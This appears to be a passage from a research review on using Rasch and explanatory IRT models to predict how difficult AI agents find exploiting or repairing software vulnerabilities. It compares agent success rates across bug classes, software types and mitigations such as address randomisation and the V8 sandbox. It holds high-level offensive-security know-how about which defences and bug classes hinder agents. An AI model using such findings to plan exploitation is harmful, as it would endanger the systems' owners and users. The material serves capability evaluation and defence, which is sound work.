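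The two methods can also disagree about which features matter. Baghaei and Kubinger describe a study of fraction problems by Chen, MacDonald and Leu (2011), with 2,612 students. All six features were significant in the joint fit, but only four were significant in a regression on the item difficulties. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the regression's small number of items. De Boeck's results suggest another explanation, that the joint fit overstated its certainty because it had no error term. Joint fitting with an error term avoids both problems. Its difficulty estimates depend mostly on the features when a task has few attempts, and more on the outcomes as the number of attempts grows.

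### Four assumptions

Explaining difficulties makes sense only if the Rasch model describes the data reasonably well, as Fischer insisted. The fit need not be perfect, since large samples nearly always reveal some statistically significant misfit, but the assumptions must not fail badly enough to change the conclusions.

The Rasch model assumes that a single ability accounts for all the differences between agents. It would fail if one agent were better at browser bugs and another at kernel bugs. GPT-5.5 exploited 29 bugs that Mythos Preview missed, but that doesn't prove such a failure, because the Rasch model treats each outcome as partly random. For two agents one logit apart, it predicts that the weaker agent will account for about 27% of the bugs that only one of them exploits. It predicts the same split for every group of bugs, so a split that reversed between bug classes would be good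 evidence of more than one ability. On CWE-bench, the leading agent does change from one weakness class to another, but this is weak evidence, since each class has 17 to 40 tasks and the top four agents are within three percentage points of each other overall.

The model also assumes that outcomes are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Tasks from the same program may not be, because an agent that works out how the program manages memory has an advantage on all of them. Repeated attempts can also be dependent if an agent keeps making the same mistake. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar success rates on CWE-bench, so the Rasch model predicts that they will have a similar number of tasks with both successes and failures. GPT-6 Astra had 44 such tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 had 66, which suggests that attempts by the same agent are not fully independent. The stages of a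 single exploit are even more clearly dependent, since later steps build on earlier ones. Ignoring this dependence counts the same evidence several times and makes the margins of error too small.

The model assumes that feature effects are additive, so a mitigation makes every bug harder by the same number of logits. In practice, a defence might stop one bug class almost completely and barely affect another. Wilson and De Boeck suggest adding a feature for the combination, but ten bug classes and five mitigations make 50 combinations. Percentages can also make additive effects look uneven. A defence that adds one logit of difficulty cuts a 50% success rate to 27% but a 95% rate only to 87%, so evaluators should use logits to check for uneven effects.

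Finally, a task must be equally difficult for every agent, apart from differences in overall ability. A model whose training data included a public exploit for a bug would exploit that bug more easily than its overall ability suggests. A model that gives up on harmless-looking bugs would do worse on those, and a scaffold with a good debugger might help with some bug classes and not others. Feature weights have a similar problem if agents solve the same task in different ways, since one agent may have to complete a step that another avoids. Evaluators can look for such differences by fitting the difficulties separately for two groups of agents. Each fit has its own arbitrary zero, so to compare the two, evaluators have to assume that at least some tasks are equally hard for both groups.

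## How well task features have predicted difficulty for AI agents

Nobody appears to have published an explanatory IRT model of exploitation that uses bug class, mitigations and primitives as features. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of agent tasks. On coding tasks, features predict difficulty fairly well when researchers already have results for other tasks in the same benchmark, but less well for a new benchmark. Two groups have fitted IRT models to security tasks, but both studied agents repairing vulnerabilities, not exploiting them.

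### Coding tasks

Ge and colleagues studied about 1,400 tasks from four coding benchmarks, none of which concerns security. Agents must fix bugs in real projects in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, make programs run faster in GSO, and complete jobs at a command line in Terminal-Bench 2.0. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a Rasch model to published agent results to estimate each task's difficulty, then used penalized regression to predict those difficulties from task features.

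Some of the features were ratings by language models. Claude Opus 4.6 read each task, its tests and its reference solution, and rated it on scales such as how much specialist knowledge it requires, how hard the cause is to find and how complex the solution is. GPT-5.4 explored the code repository and rated properties such as its size and how many places the solution would have to touch. Together, the models gave each task 28 ratings, and the main experiments used 15 of them. The researchers also tried embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text inside a language model.

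To test the predictions, they hid a fifth of the tasks, fitted the regression to the rest, and repeated this until they had hidden every task once. They scored the results by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Basis of the prediction | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
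| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's average success rate only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Ratings and embeddings | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Rasch model fitted to all results, including the hidden ones | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The last row shows the best result any set of features could be expected to achieve. Ratings and embeddings together closed 54% of the gap between the first row and the last on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30% on Terminal-Bench.

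The most useful information varied by benchmark. On GSO, ratings based on the problem statement alone scored 0.710. Adding the repository and tests raised the score only to 0.728, and adding the reference solution raised it to 0.774. On Terminal-Bench, the problem statement alone scored 0.789, almost as high as all the information combined. The GSO result is discouraging for predicting exploitation, because the equivalent of a reference solution is a working exploit, and a defender wants the prediction before anyone has written one.

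The ratings also depend on which model does the rating. In one comparison on GSO, the combined predictor scored 0.804 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main rater, 0.746 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.701 with GPT-5.4. The last score is below the baseline that ignores the tasks. GSO has only about 100 tasks, so some of the difference between these scores is probably noise. The researchers also chose the 15 ratings by hand because they were useful on these same benchmarks, which may make the scores slightly too high.

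Predictions for a new benchmark were worse. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and predicted the fourth, the ratings scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with baselines of 0.571 and 0.637 and upper limits of about 0.91. The gains over the baselines may not come entirely from the task features, because the predictor used IRT abilities, which correct for how hard the other benchmarks were, whereas the baseline used each language model's raw success rate on them.

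It was much easier to predict how a new agent would do on old tasks. Ge and colleagues modeled each agent's ability as the sum of one number for its language model and one for its scaffold. For held-out combinations of the two, their predictions scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench, both within 0.02 of the upper limit. The method needs earlier results for both the language model and the scaffold, so it can't predict how a newly released model will perform.

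### What a high AUC can hide

Krsteski and Meyer showed that a predictor can get a respectable AUC without any information about the tasks. When they gave every task in a collection of 17 benchmarks the same difficulty, the AUC was 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although these averages don't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark. Using the difficulties from the Rasch fit itself gave an AUC of 0.937.

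This happens because AUC compares runs by different agents. Suppose a strong agent solves eight of ten tasks and a weak agent solves two, and the predictor rates all ten tasks as equally hard. There are ten successful runs and ten failed ones, which make 100 pairs:

- In 64 pairs, the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In 4 pairs, the weak agent succeeded and the strong one failed, so it ranks them wrongly.
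- In 32 pairs, both runs are by the same agent, so the predictions tie and each pair counts as half.

The AUC is therefore (64 + 16) / 100 = 0.80, and the predictor has only identified the better agent.

Ge and colleagues' results mostly hold up against this criticism. Their baseline for new tasks also treats every task as equally hard, so the gain over it reflects information about tasks. But the gain is 0.06 to 0.12, which is less impressive than a headline AUC of 0.84.

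The problem would be at least as bad for exploitation, because the agents differ so much. The seven agents that Wang and colleagues ran on ExploitGym exploited between 4 and 157 bugs each. Ranking runs by their agent's total, with no information about the bugs, would give an AUC of about 0.80. An AUC of 0.80 for predicting exploitation on this benchmark may therefore reflect only differences between agents, such as Mythos Preview being better than GLM-5.1.

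### Tasks beyond coding

Krsteski and Meyer preferred rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the tasks with the order from the Rasch fit. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Their main analysis covers 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, with benchmarks ranging from mathematics to web browsing and office work. They standardized difficulty within each benchmark so that predicting which benchmarks are harder would not raise the correlation.

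The researchers derived their features from descriptions of the task, the environment and the actions available to the agent. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, then had smaller language models read this text and measured those models' entropy, which is how uncertain they were about each next piece of text. The researchers expected harder tasks to produce less predictable reasoning.

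| Features | Rank correlation, known benchmarks | Rank correlation, unseen benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features, with entropy from five models | 0.399 | 0.225 |

A correlation of 0.399 accounts for about 16% of the variation in rank, and 0.225 for about 5%. An analysis in the appendix gives somewhat higher correlations. It also found that the predictor put 68% of task pairs in the right order for known benchmarks and 60% for an unseen one, while random guessing would get 50%. Results for unseen benchmarks varied so much that the predictor was probably no better than chance on some.

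More flexible statistical methods didn't solve the problem. A random forest, which can learn complicated combinations of features, had the highest correlation on known benchmarks (0.475) but the lowest on unseen ones (0.130), presumably because it had learned quirks of the known benchmarks. A predictor trained on one collection of browser bugs could fail in the same way on bugs from another source.

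These correlations can't be compared directly with Ge and colleagues' results, which are AUCs. Krsteski and Meyer also gave their predictor less information, since its features came from descriptions and not from reference solutions or tests.

Only one of the 17 benchmarks, Cybench, is about cybersecurity. It consists of capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden string. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the full collection of agent results, of which the difficulty study used a preliminary version. Cybench accounts for 15 of the 11,891 tasks in the full collection, with eight agents and about 100 recorded results. The overall correlations of 0.399 and 0.225 therefore come almost entirely from other kinds of work. Krsteski and Meyer give no separate result for Cybench, and one would have meant little, because with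 15 tasks even an observed correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

Krsteski and Meyer also suggest using the gap between predicted and observed difficulty to find faulty tasks. A task that is much harder than predicted might be impossible, and one that is much easier might have appeared in the agents' training data. This would be useful for ExploitGym, where many of the bugs that agents failed to exploit have no reference exploit to show that they can be exploited. But the evidence is two coding tasks that OpenAI had already audited, one with missing information and one that models had probably memorized. The predictor gave both tasks the same difficulty, which was close to average. The gaps pointed in the right directions only because agents had found one task hard and the other easy, and the success rates already showed that.

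### Repairing vulnerabilities

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to CWE-bench, using only security tasks. The model estimates how difficult the tasks are, but it doesn't include a formula linking difficulty to task features. They report only separate pass rates for different programming languages and weakness classes.

The model was fit to much better data than ExploitGym offers, with 44 attempts per task and 230 of the 250 tasks solved by at least one agent. The estimates are still fairly uncertain. The researchers calculated margins of error by refitting the model to 300 resampled versions of the data, and the ability intervals of the top four agents overlap. Attempts that a company's safety filter blocked count as failures, so some tasks may look hard because they trigger the filter.

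Other researchers could take the next step, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released 100 of the tasks with all 4,400 runs. Those 100 tasks cover 91 CWE categories, too many to estimate an effect for each. Estimating effects for the ten broader weakness classes is more practical, but each class has only 4 to 16 public tasks.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to an explanatory model in *SecProbe*. They had AI agents write 353 small software projects with deliberate vulnerabilities, then tested how well nine language models, each in two scaffolds, could find and repair the vulnerabilities. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the results. They also predicted the difficulty of possible new tasks from their CWE class, software type and complexity settings, and used these predictions to choose which to generate next.

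The predictions seem to have been at least somewhat useful. Starting from the same 150 tasks, Luo and colleagues needed 244 tasks in total to reach their target measurement precision, compared with 328 when they generated new tasks at random. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show how close the predicted difficulties were to the fitted ones.

They tested the complexity settings more directly. For 30 combinations of CWE class and software type, they generated an easy, a medium and a hard version of the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each version five times. It passed 44.0% of attempts on the easy versions, 27.3% on the medium and 13.3% on the hard. The difference between easy and hard is about 1.6 logits. The three versions came out in the intended order of difficulty in 22 of the 30 sets.

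Luo and colleagues changed one group of settings at a time, so their experiment can show what causes difficulty, which Ge and colleagues' regressions can't. A more complex vulnerability lowered the pass rate by 13.3 percentage points, stricter evaluation by 10.0 and a more complex repository by 8.0. Each figure has an uncertainty of 3 to 4 points, so the order of the three is not well established. The experiment also can't measure the effect of bug class, which was the same within each set.

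The effect of vulnerability complexity may not apply to exploitation. Vulnerability complexity includes the number of vulnerabilities in the project, and an agent passes only if it repairs all of them, so more vulnerabilities make repair harder almost by definition. They would usually make exploitation easier, because an attacker needs only one that works.

*CyberCertBench* (2026) tries to explain why some cybersecurity certification exam questions are harder for models than others. It groups the questions by the models' average accuracy, has a language model describe what distinguishes each group, and checks whether another model can use those descriptions to sort new questions. This approach could help generate candidate features, but the questions test knowledge, and an agent could answer them all without being able to write an exploit.

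### How little exploitation data is public

ExploitGym is by far the largest exploitation benchmark described here, but its main runs provide little information about relative difficulty. No agent exploited 708 of the 898 bugs, so the runs can't be used to rank those 708 by difficulty.

Even the 190 bugs that at least one agent exploited are hard to separate by difficulty. With seven agents and one attempt each, a bug can have between zero and seven successes. If every agent attempts every bug, the Rasch difficulty depends only on that count, so the whole benchmark can have at most eight different difficulties. At least 129 of the 190 have only one or two successes. At most four have all seven, because the weakest agent exploited only four bugs.

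These results could support comparisons between large groups of bugs, such as browser bugs and kernel bugs, but they are much weaker for narrow bug classes. In a typical class of 20 bugs, about four would have been exploited by at least one agent. The 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 8% to 42%, so a class of that size would stand out only if it were unusually easy or hard. Estimating the effects of several features at once would require even more data.

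The response matrices in the Stanford AIMS Lab's public database are even smaller. Its *Cybench* page has complete results for eight models on 40 tasks, and all the models are from 2024 or earlier. Each score is the fraction of a task's steps that a model completed, and the best model averaged 0.257. The ordinary Rasch model requires each result to be a success or a failure, so it can't be applied to these scores without changes.

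The same database has a matrix for BountyBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, with ten agents and 24 items. Only about 67 of the 240 cells (28%) contain a result. Seven of the ten agents have a perfect score, and the lowest average is 0.91. The agents are unlikely to have been this good. The database probably has most of the successful runs and few of the failed ones, in which case treating the empty cells as missing at random would make nearly every bug look easy. The benchmark also includes finding and patching bugs, so not every success is an exploit.

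Researchers could learn more from small matrices by combining them. Ge and colleagues estimate separate abilities for language models and scaffolds, which makes this possible even when two benchmarks share few complete agents. ExploitGym and ExploitBench, for example, both include Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But the combined scale would depend on a few shared models, and combining the matrices would require assuming that those models' abilities are the same under both benchmarks' rules and time limits.

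New results from stronger agents would probably help more. GPT-6 Cyber's overall ExploitGym score doesn't distinguish among the 708 bugs. A list of the ones it exploited would split them into two groups, and success rates over repeated attempts would separate them further.

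## Bug class and type of software as predictors

Without a fitted model of exploitation, the best evidence on bug class comes from comparing agents' success rates across groups of bugs. The rates often differ by a large margin, but the groups usually differ in more than bug class.

### Bug class within one browser engine

ExploitBench's 41 bugs all come from V8. Lee and Brumley found that the eight publicly available models got furthest on type-confusion bugs in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript. Several of the models used these bugs to build primitives inside V8's sandbox. None of the eight did so with bugs in the just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns JavaScript into machine code while a program runs.

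Lee and Brumley's explanation is that a WebAssembly bug usually involves little code and few rules about types, whereas to exploit a compiler bug, an agent has to follow several rounds of optimisation and work out when the engine compiles each function. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their margins of error are also probably too narrow, because they treat every run as independent evidence even though the 359 runs on WebAssembly bugs cover only about 15 bugs.

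Bug class seemed to matter much less for Mythos Preview. Its 18 full successes were on six WebAssembly bugs, three from what Lee and Brumley call the JIT-compiler family, and nine from a "historical baseline cohort". Lee and Brumley conclude that bug class mostly stops predicting success once a model is capable enough.

That conclusion depends on how many bugs of each kind Mythos Preview attempted, which Lee and Brumley don't report. Their run counts give a good idea, though. Nine models with three runs each make at most 27 runs per bug, and the groups must add up to 41 bugs:

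| Group | Runs | Possible number of bugs | Best estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebAssembly | 359 | 14–16 | 15 |
| JIT compiler | 226 | 9–11 | 9 |
| JavaScript | 102 | 4–6 | 4 |
| Other | 321 | 12–14 | 13 |

By the best estimates, Mythos Preview exploited 6 of 15 WebAssembly bugs (40%) and 3 of 9 compiler bugs (33%). These rates are similar, but their 95% intervals are wide, at 20% to 64% for WebAssembly bugs and 12% to 65% for compiler bugs. Even if Mythos Preview had failed on all nine compiler bugs, an exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The sample is therefore too small to show that bug class stopped mattering.

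The bug-class labels are also a problem. Lee and Brumley list the three compiler-family successes under Maglev, Ignition and explicit resource management, but only Maglev is a compiler. Ignition is V8's interpreter, and explicit resource management is a JavaScript feature. If only the Maglev bug counts as a compiler bug, Mythos Preview exploited one of about nine compiler bugs, and bug class again looks important.

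"Historical" isn't a bug class, and it doesn't mean old, since all 41 bugs date from 2024 or later. If this cohort is the same as the "other" group, Mythos Preview exploited about 9 of its 13 bugs and 9 of the remaining 28. The largest difference in Mythos Preview's results would then be between groups that aren't defined by bug class.

Lee and Brumley also judged the models by different outcomes. They judged the public models mainly by whether they built primitives inside the sandbox, and Mythos Preview by whether it reached code execution. Mythos Preview built those primitives on 35 of the 41 bugs, leaving only six failures that bug class could explain. The public models never reached code execution in the standard runs, so they show no differences in that outcome for bug class to explain. Bug class could have the same effect in logits on all nine models and still appear to matter much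 less for Mythos Preview.

### Userspace, browser and kernel

ExploitGym has many more bugs, and Wang and colleagues report its results by type of software. These are the successes in the two-hour runs with standard defences off:

| Model | Userspace (520 bugs) | V8 (185 bugs) | Linux kernel (193 bugs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 (20.6%) | 38 (20.5%) | 12 (6.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 (13.7%) | 27 (14.6%) | 22 (11.4%) |
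| GPT-5.4 | 38 (7.3%) | 15 (8.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (2.3%) | 2 (1.1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (1.9%) | 2 (1.1%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (0.8%) | 3 (1.6%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.8%) | 0 | 0 |

The success rates don't support Wang and colleagues' description of V8 as substantially harder than userspace. The three strongest models did about equally well on both, and the other four succeeded on 1.4% of their userspace attempts and 0.9% of their V8 attempts. V8 has fewer successes mainly because there were fewer V8 bugs to attempt. V8 could still be harder if a larger share of the userspace bugs is impossible to exploit, but the success rates alone can't show that.

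The kernel does look harder for every model that exploited more than a handful of bugs. Wang and colleagues give four reasons:

- All running processes share the kernel's memory, so its layout is hard to predict.
- Many kernel bugs are race conditions, which depend on timing.
- The kernel behaves differently from one version or configuration to the next.
- Debugging is difficult, and a crash leaves little information behind.

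The reliance on timing is a property of the bug, but the other three are properties of the software, so a bug of the same class might be easier to exploit in an ordinary program.

How much harder the kernel is to exploit than userspace depends on the model. GPT-5.5's success rate was only slightly lower on the kernel, while Mythos Preview's was more than two thirds lower. As a result, GPT-5.5 led on the kernel by 22 to 12, although Mythos Preview led on both other types of software.

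The Rasch model can't easily account for this. Among the bugs that only one of two agents exploits, it predicts that each agent's share will be about the same whatever the type of software. But GPT-5.5's share varied by more than luck can explain. The published totals imply that it was at least 65% on the kernel (22 of 34, if the two agents exploited none of the same kernel bugs) and at most 22% on everything else (19 of 85, if GPT-5.5 also exploited all 12 of Mythos Preview's kernel bugs).

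The difference may come from the scaffolds rather than the language models. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex CLI and Mythos Preview in Claude Code, with an extra file of instructions, and one scaffold may suit kernel work better. Either way, a statistical model of these results would need a separate kernel ability for each agent, or at least a term that lets the kernel's difficulty vary between agents.

The agents succeeded more often on V8 bugs reported by people than on those found by ClusterFuzz. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the bugs themselves, since people tend to report more serious ones. But the agents also started from different inputs. For human-reported bugs, they received the triggering input attached to the report. ClusterFuzz's test cases are private, so for its bugs the researchers used inputs from the tests that came with each patch. An input from someone trying to demonstrate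 a security problem may be a better starting point than one written to check a fix.

### Web applications and libraries

Studies of web vulnerabilities, unlike ExploitGym and ExploitBench, often require the agent to install the software first, which affects the results for each class.

In *CVE-Genie*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 841 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities with a team of agents built on OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini. The agents had to install the vulnerable version, write an exploit and write a program that checked whether it worked. They succeeded on 428 vulnerabilities (51%), which covered 141 of the 186 CWE categories in the sample. The standard for success was easier to meet than ExploitGym's, because an exploit only had to produce the effect described in the vulnerability report, such as a crash or a freeze.

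The success rate varied a lot by bug class. It was 79% for flaws where a hostile input makes text matching extremely slow, 52% for SQL injection and 46% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another user's browser. It was 30% for use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The rate also varied by type of software, at 29% for mobile software, 18% for desktop applications and 8% for blockchain systems.

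Many of the failures came from installing the vulnerable software. In a trial on 60 vulnerabilities, the model that was best at installation set up the software correctly for 32, and the system then produced valid exploits for 16 of those. Ullah and colleagues also examined 25 runs by hand and found that most of the variation between attempts came from installation. One attempt failed because an agent had changed a system setting, and a fresh attempt succeeded.

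Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, measured the stages separately for 80 web vulnerabilities. The table shows their results for the best combination, the OpenHands scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4. The counts follow from the percentages they report:

| Bug class | Bugs | Software installed | Flaw triggered when researchers supplied the installation | Whole task completed in at least one of three tries |
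| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype pollution (altering defaults that JavaScript objects share) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Cross-site request forgery (making a logged-in user's browser send a request) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 11 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 19 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Server-side request forgery (making the server send a request) | 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
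| Remote code execution | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 23 | 14 | 18 |

The bug classes where complete successes were most common are mostly those whose software the agent could install. Prototype pollution usually affects libraries, which need little more than a package installation. The other classes affect running services, which may need a database, a web front end and other components that work together. The agent rarely got the more complicated services running.

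Installation can't be the whole explanation, because the agent still did much worse on some classes when the researchers supplied a working installation. Logging in was another obstacle, since many of the vulnerable functions were available only to logged-in users and the study didn't allow agents to use a browser. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of login help on the 12 SQL injection bugs. The agent triggered 8% of them with no login information, 50% when told to log in by itself, and 67% when given a login token. SQL injection had the lowest trigger rate of any class in the table without login help, but its rate with the token was higher than any other class's rate without such help.

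Most of SQL injection's apparent difficulty in this study therefore came from the login requirement. This shows that a class's success rate can change greatly while the bugs stay the same. The experiment doesn't show that SQL injection is easier than the other classes, because they might also have improved with a token.

Success rates for the same bug class also differed between the two studies. The rate for SQL injection was 52% in CVE-Genie and 0% in Liu and colleagues' study, and for cross-site scripting it was 46% and 16%. CVE-Genie's agents received patches and security advisories where these existed, while the agents in the other study worked from the source code and a description. A class weight estimated from one study would predict the other's results poorly. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer agents probably fail less often because of installation problems.

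### What a class label can stand for

A bug's class often indicates what type of software it is in. SQL injection occurs in applications with databases, and JIT-compiler bugs occur only in programs that contain such a compiler. If every bug of a class comes from the same type of software, no statistical method can separate the effect of the class from the effect of the software. Memory-safety bugs are better suited to separating the two effects because they occur in userspace programs, browsers and the kernel. ExploitGym covers all three, and its results could help if someone published them by class within each type of software.

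Labels can also overlap, because "type confusion" describes the kind of error and "compiler bug" describes its location. ExploitBench separates WebAssembly type confusion from compiler bugs, but the ExploitGym bug that GPT-5.4 turned into code execution in 71 minutes was a type confusion in the Maglev compiler. Lee and Brumley's class comparison mostly compares parts of V8.

Even a precise CWE category covers very different bugs. For example, one SQL injection flaw may be in a public search box and another behind an administrator's login.

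The age of the bugs also complicates the comparison. The slides *JS Engine Security in 2025* (2025) divide the history of JavaScript-engine bugs into three phases. Early bugs were fairly local and shallow, compiler optimisation bugs became prominent from about 2017, and WebAssembly bugs followed from about 2023. Researchers have therefore had longer to publish explanations of compiler bugs, giving models more to learn from. This should have made compiler bugs easier for the public models, but the models did worse on them, so the true difference between the classes may be larger than Lee and Brumley observed. However, the slides describe recent WebAssembly as nearly as complex as the JavaScript part of the engine, which casts some doubt on the explanation that WebAssembly bugs are simpler to understand.

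The effect of documentation is clearer in CVE-Genie, where some reports came with a public proof of concept and others didn't. Across all classes, the difference was small, with the published percentages implying success rates of about 54% with a proof of concept and 48% without. For authentication bypass, in which an attacker gets past a login check, the rates were 100% and 36%. Without a proof of concept, the agents reproduced none of the flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands. All ten use-after-free bugs lacked a proof of concept, so their 30% success rate may reflect missing documentation as much as the difficulty of the class.

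Ullah and colleagues also took 15 vulnerabilities that their system had reproduced consistently and tested it again with parts of the reports removed. The system reproduced 11 without the advisories, 10 without the patches and 9 with only the description. Bug class can't explain this drop, because the bugs were the same in every test. Some of it could be chance, since the researchers had chosen bugs that the system had always reproduced.

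Exploits for some bug classes are also easier to verify. A program that freezes or reports a specific error clearly shows that an exploit worked, but some memory-safety bugs left no visible sign. Classes whose effects are harder to observe would therefore look harder to exploit than they are. When Ullah and colleagues reviewed 50 reported failures by hand, they found 12 correct exploits that the system had rejected for lack of proof. If that share holds for all 413 failures, about 100 of them were successes, and the overall success rate was closer to 63% than 51%.

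A defender could still use bug class to predict whether an agent will succeed, even without knowing why the two are related, as long as new bugs and agents resemble the old ones. The predictions would fail if one of the underlying causes changed. For example, a model fitted to Liu and colleagues' results would rate SQL injection as very hard to exploit, so it would badly underestimate an agent that could log in reliably.

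## What security mitigations do to success rates

Researchers can switch a defence on or off for the same bug, whereas to study the effect of a bug's class they have to compare different bugs. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the standard defences off, then switched the defences on and had the agents retry the tasks they had solved. The agents failed most of these retries.

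### What the defences protect

ExploitGym has two switches for each type of software. One is always a form of address randomisation, and the other depends on the software:

- Address randomisation makes the location of code and data in memory unpredictable.
- Stack canaries, used in the userspace programs, are secret values that reveal when something has overwritten the address a function will return to.
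- The V8 heap sandbox stops a corrupted JavaScript object from giving direct access to the rest of the program's memory.
- Limits on user namespaces stop ordinary Linux processes from gaining extra privileges that would let them reach more of the kernel's code.

The namespace limits may make some bugs impossible to reach. If so, no finite change in logits could represent the limits' effect on those bugs.

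### Successes with the defences off and on

The percentages show how many of each model's original successes it repeated with the defences on:

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 (23%) | 38 → 17 (45%) | 12 → 3 (25%) | 157 → 45 (29%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 (14%) | 27 → 3 (11%) | 22 → 8 (36%) | 120 → 21 (18%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 (5%) | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 (6%) |
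| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 → 0 |
| All models | 246 → 37 (15%) | 87 → 20 (23%) | 36 → 12 (33%) | 369 → 69 (19%) |

The 69 remaining successes probably cover fewer than 69 bugs, because a bug that two models exploited counts twice. They cover at least 50 bugs, which is the sum of the best model's count for each type of software.

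The four weakest models had 38 successes between them and repeated none. At GPT-5.5's overall rate, they would have repeated about seven, and the chance of repeating none would have been below 0.1%. The evidence about any one of these models is much weaker. Even Opus 4.6, with 15 successes, would have had about a 6% chance of repeating none at that rate.

The relative gaps between the stronger models grew when the defences were on. Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 with the defences off and 2.1 times as many with them on. GPT-5.4's total fell from nearly half of GPT-5.5's to a seventh. Tasks with the defences on may therefore be better for comparing strong agents, but they are useless for comparing weak ones that all score zero.

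### Why a single penalty doesn't fit

The simplest explanatory model would give the defences the same weight for every bug and agent. When successes are rare, this fixed penalty reduces each agent's successes by roughly the same proportion, so the percentages in the table are a reasonable rough check of the model.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differ most clearly on V8. With mitigations, Mythos Preview went from 38 successes to 17 out of 185 bugs, a reduction of about 0.9 logits if we assume it would still have failed on the bugs it couldn't exploit without them. The same reduction would have left GPT-5.5 with about 12 of its 27 successes, but it kept only 3. If both models had the same chance of repeating a V8 success, a difference this large would occur about 0.6% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence because V8 is the most striking of three comparisons.

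A separate penalty for each type of software wouldn't solve the problem. Mythos Preview kept a larger share of its successes on V8 than on any other software, while GPT-5.5 kept its smallest share on V8 and its largest on the kernel. The kernel numbers are too small to show which model does better against the kernel's defences, but the V8 result alone is hard to reconcile with the same penalty for both models.

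An evaluator could instead estimate a penalty for every combination of model and type of software. With seven models and three types of software, that would mean estimating 21 penalties from 69 successes, 66 of which came from two models.

Each model retried only the bugs it had already exploited, so some of the difference may come from the bugs and not the models. The V8 collection includes some flaws in the sandbox itself, and turning the sandbox on presumably does less to stop exploits of those. If Mythos Preview had exploited more of them than GPT-5.5, that alone would have let it keep more of its successes. A comparison limited to the 91 bugs that both models exploited would be fairer, but Wang and colleagues don't report one.

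This problem matters less for the weaker models. Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 also exploited 57 of the 61 bugs that the five weaker models exploited, so an unusually difficult set of bugs is unlikely to explain the weaker models' losses.

### Successes that would have disappeared anyway

Repeating only the successes exaggerates the effect of the defences, because some of those successes were lucky. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of exploiting each of 10 bugs, a 50% chance for each of 20 and a 10% chance for each of 70. On average it exploits 26 of the 100. If it tries those 26 again under identical conditions, it succeeds on only about 14. A second attempt at all 100 would again produce about 26 successes, but about 12 would be on bugs it failed to exploit the first time, which an evaluator who repeats only the successes would miss.

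Mythos Preview's six-hour run gives some idea of the size of this effect in ExploitGym. The model had exploited 127 bugs two hours into that run, compared with 157 in the main two-hour run, so at least 30 of its original successes did not recur in the same amount of time, apparently with the defences still off. If that is typical, the 45 successes with the defences on should be compared with at most 127 rather than 157, which would raise the share of successes that survived the defences from 29% to at least 35%.

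Luck probably doesn't explain most of the drop, though. Mythos Preview had 204 successes by the end of the six hours. At most 49 were on bugs that no agent had exploited in the main runs, and at most 33 were on bugs that only other agents had exploited. At least 122 were therefore repeats of its original 157, so most of those original successes were repeatable when it had more time and no defences to deal with.

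The two-hour time limit could also account for some of the losses. Mythos Preview's successful runs in the main test took 55 minutes on average, and GPT-5.5's took 50. If a defence adds work to an exploit, some runs that would otherwise have succeeded may run out of time.

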